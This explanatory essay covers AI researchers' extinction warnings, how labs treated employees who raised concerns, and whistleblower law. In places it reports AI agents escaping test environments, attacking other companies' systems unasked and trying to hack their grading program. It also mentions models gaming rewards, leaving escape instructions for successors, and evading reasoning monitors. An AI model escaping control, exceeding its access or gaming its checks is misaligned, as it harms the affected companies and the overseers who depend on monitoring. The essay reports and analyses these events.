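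AI progress explains why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds better than the source of the warnings does. Hinton had already heard the case for existential risk from Bostrom, and Bengio had already read it in Russell's book. Both said they changed their minds because AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

Insiders have more recently given the same reason. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the idea of AI systems designing ever better AI systems was abstract and futuristic until recent models made it plausible. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking for the means to slow automated AI research if necessary. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, commented that the speed of progress kept surprising her even though she repeatedly updated her predictions.

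Concern among researchers now seems widespread. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in late summer 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But people can favour this because they worry about job losses or the concentration of power, without expecting extinction.

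The two explanations are compatible. Progress may have convinced a few eminent researchers, whose reputations then made it easier for others to discuss the subject without embarrassment. That would explain why people became more willing to support safety research and sign statements while their estimates of the risk stayed about the same. If so, the eminent researchers did more to get the argument a hearing than to persuade their colleagues of it.

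### The warnings of November 2026

Christiano has been an insider in AI research for a decade. He helped develop the method of training models from human feedback, which made chatbots like ChatGPT possible, and led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. In Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (September 2026), he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He was responding to a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic.

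In November he went further at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he blamed training that rewards models for high scores, which can teach them to game the grading instead of helping people. This is another of the five problems he and his colleagues set out in 2016, using a cleaning robot as their main example. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

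Some current lab employees agree that the risk is high. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high".

The sceptics include insiders who are just as distinguished. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe below 1 percent. He doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, so he left Meta in 2025 to start a company based on a different approach. Many of his colleagues shared this doubt. In an AAAI survey that predates the models of 2026, 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly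 all intellectual tasks.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection that depends less on what the models can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that people can control it by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. Sceptical researchers who want an insider's view can therefore choose an insider who already agrees with them.

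## How have AI labs treated employees who warned?

AI labs let their staff say in public that AI could be catastrophic. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a statement in which more than a thousand lab employees warned that AI might advance beyond human control. But labs have dismissed several employees who raised concerns. The companies gave other reasons, most often that the employee had mishandled confidential information, and have seldom published enough evidence for outsiders to check those claims.

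### Google and the "stochastic parrots" paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. Gebru was known for a 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified 35 percent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men.

That autumn Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the risks of ever larger language models. Google was building such models and already used one to interpret search queries. The paper mostly reviewed published research, and made four main arguments:

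- Large models cost a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change may benefit least from them. One estimate in the paper put the emissions from designing and training a single model at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.
- Text from the internet overrepresents the people who write most of it. OpenAI had trained its model GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users linked to, and about two thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Collecting more text does not fix this, and makes it harder for anyone to document what the collection contains.
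- A model strings words together according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning", and readers supply the meaning themselves. Hence the parrot in the title ("stochastic" means governed by chance).
- People can misuse fluent text, for example to fill an extremist forum with convincing posts, and a fluent mistranslation is hard to spot.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" urged developers to spend more on choosing and documenting their data, and to weigh the risks before building a model. It did not discuss extinction. Its third argument has held up worst, since language models have now proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

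In November 2020 a Google vice president told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said she had submitted it for internal review one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of her team replied that Google rarely enforced the two-week requirement.

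Dean had a point about at least one number. The paper had taken its 284-tonne estimate from other researchers, and the next year Dean and several colleagues calculated that it was about 88 times too high for the way Google had actually developed that model. Reviewers usually ask for a correction when they find an error like this.

Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not tell her. She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, urging them to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents changed nothing. Google replied that it accepted her resignation and was making it immediate because parts of that email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

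Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter protesting Timnit Gebru's departure. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that it had led some staff to question their place at Google. The company later changed its procedures for research reviews and employee departures, but did not rehire her.

Mitchell used a program to search her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal. The paper came out in March, listing her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The dispute had made it far better known than most papers on AI ethics.

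### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned within hours of each other. They had led a team working on how to control superintelligence, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Fortune (2024) noted that three other people who had worked on safety there had already left: Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner.

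Sutskever left OpenAI with a friendly message. According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and then joined Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do.

OpenAI's agreement for departing staff restricted criticism much more tightly. Vox reported that month that it contained a lifelong promise not to disparage the company and barred people from mentioning that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to give up about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. This makes his criticism a clear example of a warning against interest.

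Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that contained the provision and had his signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and released former employees from it, except where the clause was mutual. In August, according to the investor site CapEdge, Altman said that OpenAI had removed both the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity. Staff still had to keep the company's secrets.

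Anthropic, like OpenAI, had included such clauses in some of its severance agreements. It acknowledged this that July and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising a safety concern.

Employees also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors. They alleged that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive and made staff get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities (Press Herald, 2024). In a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, senators noted that OpenAI's code of conduct required suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

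### The right to warn

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". Six signed anonymously. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) summarises the aim as letting researchers raise concerns inside the company and in public without fear of retaliation. The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

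1. Not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have earned.
2. To set up an anonymous way of reporting risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent body.
3. To let current and former employees discuss risks in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

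OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was important and already had an anonymous hotline. By then it had largely met the first request. The fourth is much harder for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and the company could not undo a disclosure. But a company that rejects the fourth request could lawfully silence a warning by classifying the evidence as confidential.

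Neel Nanda signed in his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and he was still there in 2026 when he called the risk of extinction "ridiculously high". Kokotajlo, who had left, could also give specifics. A letter to Altman from Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, describes how GPT-4 was tested in India in 2022, as part of Microsoft's Bing, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. An outsider could have criticised OpenAI's safety culture but would not have known about the test.

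After OpenAI changed its exit papers, former employees still raised concerns about how freely its staff could publish research. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that about half of the staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left, and described a "chilling effect" on those who wanted to publish research on its risks. An economic researcher who left in 2025 also accused OpenAI of suppressing unwelcome findings. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* said the company had expanded its economic research.

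Two dismissals in this period are hard to interpret. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. He also said OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sending board members a memo about its weak security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

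In February 2026, KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarised a report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

### Pacing the frontier

The 1,171 lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 addressed the US government, not their employers. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the government to back an international effort to create the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

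Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the staff wanted the option to pause or slow down in case they needed it later, and did not ask anyone to do so at the time.

Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist) and Anca Dragan (who leads AI safety at Google). Stan mentions no official endorsement from Google or Meta.

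Some signatories used much stronger language in their personal comments than the statement did. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Saying this while giving one's name and employer might have seemed reckless a few years earlier, but by July 2026 Gao had signed alongside 393 colleagues, about a third of all the signatories.

The statement is still a weak test of how labs treat dissent, because employees who signed it were agreeing with the chief scientist. The signatories accused no company of wrongdoing, and the remedy they asked for would slow a lab's rivals as well as the lab itself.

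### The dismissals of October 2026

Two months later OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the statement used. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for an inquiry by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, into how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in.

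When the news came out on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company later described a pattern of misconduct but did not say what information was involved. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it called the conduct a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

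Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests.

The three answered the various allegations and rumours in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave these replies:

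| Allegation or rumour | Their reply |
| --- | --- |
| They leaked a story to The Information about model designs that are harder to monitor | They did not, they do not know who did, and the story undermined their own work |
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | He tried to follow the company's policies, which it was still developing during the inquiry |
| Balesni had improper contact with outsiders | He was working on an agreement between companies, kept senior people informed and removed sensitive details |
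| Wang opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to end it. She opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| They shared a memo meant for the board | Nobody at OpenAI had asked them about it, and they believe the assumption is mistaken |

Balesni's project concerned monitorability, which is how well people or other programs can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but some new designs would leave less of it to read. Pachocki had himself said in public that this safeguard was fragile and getting worse, so Balesni was raising a concern that at least one of OpenAI's leaders shared.

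The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors access similar to that of employees, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to say clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if people could now lose their jobs for conduct "considered normal last month", nobody at OpenAI could know what was allowed.

More details emerged on 22 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. OpenAI had not approved Signal for work, but said this was not the only reason for the firings.

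People may use disappearing messages to hide something or simply as a routine security habit. OpenAI can reasonably object to them, because a company investigating a leak or expecting a lawsuit needs records of what its staff told outsiders. The missing messages also make it harder for the researchers to prove that the chats contained nothing confidential.

The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. A company can have a written rule that employees often break when working with outsiders, and their managers may know it. Someone fired under that rule could have broken it, as the company says, and still be right that everyone did the same. An independent reviewer could settle much of the dispute by comparing what the three did with what OpenAI had tolerated from their colleagues.

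On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and sent 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. One question was whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply.

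### Where an employee can take a warning

An employee can warn a manager, use an internal hotline, write to the board, report to a public authority or talk to the press. The people who hear an internal warning can change the plan most quickly, but they are often the ones who made it. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The Hugging Face break-in happened some months later.

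Board members can overrule managers, but they depend on those managers for most of their information, and Aschenbrenner's experience suggests that writing to the board directly can have repercussions for an employee. The SEC can pay a whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in a large case. But it enforces securities law, so an employee would have to show, for example, that the company misled its investors about safety.

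California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written to protect AI lab employees who warn of danger. It bars developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their directors every quarter. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

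The protection depends on whom the employee tells:

| Recipient | Does SB 53 protect the report? |
| --- | --- |
| A manager with authority over the employee | Yes |
| A colleague on safety work who has the power to investigate or fix the problem | Yes |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | No |
| A journalist or the public | No |

Korbak's conversations with METR would therefore probably not count as protected reports, even if he had used them to warn of a danger. The three could still argue that OpenAI punished them for raising concerns with their managers, but in their letter they mostly offer a different defence, that they were doing their jobs.

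### When the danger breaks no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. The "Right to Warn" signatories objected that this leaves out many of the risks they worried about, because governments had not yet regulated them. In 1975 the IEEE tried to fill a similar gap for the BART engineers by asking a court to recognise an unwritten duty to protect the public.

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco finds that a new model can hide its intentions from the company's monitors. Managers read the report, follow their published safety policy and release the model. Nobody has broken a law. California's general whistleblower statute would not help the researcher, but SB 53 might. It covers a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has violated anything. A catastrophic risk here means a risk of contributing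 to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

The researcher could take this finding to the attorney general, but SB 53 covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. It might not protect an engineer who trains models. Many of these employees worry most that no lab has a workable plan for superintelligence, and they might also struggle to show that this is a *specific* danger.

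Protecting a researcher who warns of a danger does not remove the danger. Under SB 53, the attorney general can penalise a company that breaks the law's rules on publishing safety policies and reporting incidents, but cannot block a model because it is dangerous.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who disclose information publicly, including to the press, if internal and official channels have failed or if the danger to the public is imminent. But the directive covers breaches of EU law, so a danger that breaks no law would usually fall outside it.

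U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, and would stop companies from making staff waive that protection. Congress has not passed it. The House Democrats who wrote to Altman asked him to commit voluntarily to something close to what the bill would require.

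### What gets people punished

Labs' treatment of employees who warn seems to depend little on how alarming the warning is. *Stochastic Parrots*, a literature review, was mild compared with Gao's comment about a deadly race or Evan Hubinger's public statement, while working at Anthropic, that AI could kill everyone. The treatment may depend more on the target of the criticism. Gao blamed a race that no company could stop alone, while Gebru criticised how her managers were treating her and her paper. Leike accused OpenAI by name, but only after he had resigned.

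Speaking out as a large group protects employees. OpenAI could hardly have fired all 394 signatories, even if it had disliked what they wrote. But the thousands of Google employees who protested on Gebru's behalf did not get her job back, so speaking out with colleagues from the start is probably safer than relying on their support afterwards.

Seniority gives employees less protection than one might expect. Gebru and Mitchell led a team, and the OpenAI executive who opposed erotic content in ChatGPT was also senior. Pachocki and Amodei were in no danger over *Pacing the Frontier*, but their companies agreed with it.

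Whether employees raised their concerns internally or with outsiders does not explain the pattern well either. The experiments on group criticism suggest that members who take complaints to outsiders will face trouble, and Korbak's contact with METR seems to fit. But *Pacing the Frontier* was a very public warning, while Gebru sent her email to an internal list and Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board.

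Google gave breaches of confidentiality as a reason for firing Mitchell, and OpenAI gave the same reason for firing Aschenbrenner and the three researchers in 2026. These firings may mean that labs tolerate opinions but punish people who endanger secrets, which are very valuable in a race between companies. Confidentiality rules could also give a manager an easy excuse to remove a critic. People who investigate safety problems have more chances than most to break these rules, because they handle sensitive material every day and often need to discuss it with outsiders.

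To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know how many employees broke the same rules without criticising anyone, and what happened to them. No lab has published such figures. An employee who wants to warn can reduce the risk of being disciplined by leaving out confidential details, but those details are often what only an insider knows.

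## Why did one resignation in September 2026 reach Congress when earlier ones had not?

Jacob Coxon's warning probably spread so far because AI agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, and because senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly agreed with him within a day. Earlier departures had drawn some attention in Congress, where senators wrote to OpenAI in 2024 about its treatment of staff. But BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a broader reaction this time, including from lawmakers who rarely push hard on AI, though most of that reaction consisted of statements.

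### What Coxon said

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage when a model gains much of its general ability by learning from a very large dataset, so his job was to make models more capable rather than safer. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry.

He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also said that executives choose sensible phrasing for the press but "express fear privately" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*, a technology blog post). He suggested that a temporary ban on improving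 models' capabilities might be necessary.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own safety rules. In Axios' *Scoop*, he says he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he also says a company under pressure to race will eventually have to "cut corners".

Coxon worked at Anthropic only briefly, though sources disagree about how long. He told Axios that he had been there for four months, which implies he joined in about May, and that he left two months before his equity would have vested. But paddo cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, in a reply reproduced by Osterhout (2026) in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon's account is the better guide because it is first-hand and its figures match the six months he said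 employees must serve before their equity vests. By any of these accounts he was a newcomer, and in the experiments on group criticism, newcomers' criticism was received no better than outsiders'.

### Three resignations compared

Seven months earlier, Mrinank Sharma had also resigned from Anthropic. He had a doctorate in machine learning from Oxford and led the team that tried to stop Claude from helping people build biological weapons or flattering them into false beliefs. *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First* quotes his letter, in which he wrote that the world was "in peril" and that Anthropic's employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". People online made fun of the letter, which had footnotes and ended with a poem by William Stafford.

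Sharma's job was more senior than Coxon's and more relevant. He also described pressures he had seen inside the company, which is closer to evidence than Coxon's worry about what racing would lead to. If a critic's knowledge decided how far a warning spread, Sharma's should have spread further. The view counts below come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, except the later count for Coxon, which comes from paddo.

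| Resignation | Views on X | Had AI agents recently broken out of tests? | US opinion on data centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | No | Hardly an issue |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | No | Turning against them |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 100 million within days, 169 million by 13 September | Yes | Mostly opposed |

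Views are a rough measure, because one person can account for several. Sharma's post got about 5,000 reposts, or one for every 200 views, while Coxon's got 164,000, or one for roughly every 1,000. So Coxon's post does not seem to have affected each reader more strongly. It reached many more people, including many who would not normally read about AI and were probably less likely to repost it.

### What he gave up

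Giving up his equity made Coxon harder to dismiss. He could tell anyone who suspected him of talking up AI to sell it that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

But the equity he gave up can't explain most of the early spread. The Associated Press reported that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Axios revealed the lost equity only after interviewing him the next day. Daniel Kokotajlo had also put his equity at risk in 2024, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and the reaction was not comparable.

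Coxon also kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still had money at stake. Talk of all-powerful AI might raise the value of those shares, but the ban he suggested would probably lower it. On balance, his warning went against his interests, though less than the headlines about his Anthropic equity suggested.

### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and gave a numerical estimate of the risk. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

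Paddo thinks these replies explain the view count, because they turned one person's claim into something closer to a disclosure by the company's own staff. The blog says previous resignations met with silence from inside, although Sam Altman did reply to Leike's. Altman did not, however, confirm that the technology might kill everyone.

Coxon's most startling claim was about what people in the labs believe, which his colleagues were ideally placed to confirm or deny. Their testimony was much weaker evidence of whether the belief is correct, because they had read much of the same research and worked for the same company.

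Agreement among colleagues can't be enough to explain the response, because more than a thousand lab employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and the reaction was much smaller. A named person quitting, followed by a named superior saying he was right, may make a better story than a list of signatures.

The replies also seem to go against the prediction that colleagues will resent a member who takes criticism outside the group. But only a few employees replied, and any who resented Coxon had good reason to keep quiet. Many of his colleagues also disliked the race he criticised, which may have made his criticism easier for them to accept.

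### The summer's incidents

Between May and July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that OpenAI began to disclose the incidents only at the end of July, and that an investigation in August found they were much worse than the company's first announcements had implied. The three have campaigned against superintelligence for years, but Anthropic's chief executive gives a similarly alarming account of the attack on one of those companies, Hugging Face. Anthropic also reported less severe incidents of its own.

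Congress was already responding before Coxon resigned. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats signed letters in August asking both labs to explain themselves and calling for hearings. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one letter asked OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints.

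These incidents best explain the response in Congress. They gave lawmakers actual events to ask about, which neither Leike nor Sharma could offer. They also made Coxon's claim that AI could escape human control easier to picture, even though he hadn't worked on the incidents and revealed nothing new about them.

### Hostility to data centres

Lichtenberg adds that Coxon's warning reached a public already angry with the industry. Several pollsters found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was good, and 77 percent were worried about electricity prices. Gallup found that at least 71 percent opposed having one nearby, more than opposed a nuclear plant. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who belong to different parties, had both moved to pause or restrict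 construction.

This could help explain why politicians in both parties thought it safe to criticise AI companies. It explains the post's reach less convincingly, since people who resent a higher electricity bill may not care about superintelligence. The bill that House leaders scheduled the following week dealt narrowly with data centres, which suggests that the two issues were separate.

### Three kinds of cascade

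In a cascade, people say or believe something because they see others doing the same, so a small difference at the start can grow into a large one. Three kinds of cascade might apply here.

A preference cascade starts with people who hide their opinion because stating it is risky, and who will speak once enough others have. Suppose ten researchers all privately think their lab is moving too fast. The first will say so regardless, the second will if one other person has, the third if two have, and so on. Once the first speaks, all ten do. But if the second researcher waits for two others instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows, even though the group's private opinions are nearly the same as before.

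In an information cascade, people treat what others say as evidence. For example, each person might have a private clue that is right two times out of three, and people might announce in turn whether they believe a claim. If the first two say yes, the third should say yes even if their own clue points to no, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same. Thousands of people may then agree based on two clues, and in this example both clues will be wrong one time in five.

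In an availability cascade, each report of a danger makes it seem more plausible and prompts more reports, because people tend to judge a danger as more likely when examples come to mind easily. Lichtenberg attributes the idea to Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. As Lichtenberg stresses, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

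According to paddo, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade. The replies from Coxon's colleagues fit that description, as do posts by two OpenAI safety employees who said the labs should slow down. But many lab employees had already said alarming things under their own names in July, so fewer of them had hidden opinions left to reveal by September. The other two kinds of cascade probably describe the public better. Few people on X can judge a claim about superintelligence, but they could all see that others, including the singer Sheryl Crow, were taking it seriously.

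Cascades are better at explaining how a reaction grows than what starts it. Almost any large reaction looks like a cascade afterwards, and the trigger can be as trivial as the time of day someone posts.

The early attention to Coxon's posts was partly planned. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026), a critic of the AI safety movement, calls this an apparently coordinated effort. Paddo replies that it was an ordinary press embargo, which anyone with a message might arrange. Both can be right. The planning does not affect whether the warning was true, but it may have supplied the first few visible supporters that a cascade needs.

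No one can measure how much each factor contributed, because there are only three resignations to compare and the factors changed at about the same time. Between February and September, the incidents happened, opinion on data centres hardened and colleagues became more willing to speak.

### What the critics said

Some people thought Coxon was wrong. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the prospect of extinction "absolutely preposterous". President Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, according to Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*.

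People can evidently support a response to a warning they don't believe. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), an anonymous senior House Democrat said "I think he's wrong" and added that people usually lose credibility when they make extreme predictions. Yet the same lawmaker supported a proposed select committee on AI because it would save other members' staff from having to learn the subject.

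Others objected that the warning contained nothing to act on. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and wanted proof of specific negligence. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed no private information about them.

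Krietzberg's description is accurate, and Coxon's remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety supports it. Regulators can't investigate a general worry, but a general warning has some advantages. Leaking confidential documents could have exposed Coxon to legal trouble, and Hubinger could not have endorsed a leak as easily as he endorsed a statement about what his colleagues believe. Forlini suggests that the lack of detail may also make it easier for other researchers to speak up.

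### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. He had just published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for this. The first is that AI had become much better at building its own successors since about the summer, and might come to improve faster than people could understand or control it. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which, he wrote, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

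He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, partly because some forms of coordination raise legal problems.
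3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

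Coxon and Amodei largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do and who should decide. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to The Next Web, Coxon also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build superintelligence. Amodei wanted governments involved, but under his plan Anthropic would keep building in the meantime.

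In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially if led by the company currently winning. This objection applies more to the choice of how fast to go than to Amodei's first step, which lets outsiders check what Anthropic does.

It is also unclear how much Coxon influenced the essay. The resignation was not one of the two reasons Amodei gave, and four days is not long to draft such a plan and get a company to commit to it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a slowdown two days before Coxon resigned.

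### What had changed by December

Within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. Among Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI. But the House was scheduled to meet for only four more days before the November elections, and Solender found no sign that Republican leaders considered the matter urgent. Many Democrats talked about dealing with it in 2027 if they won a majority.

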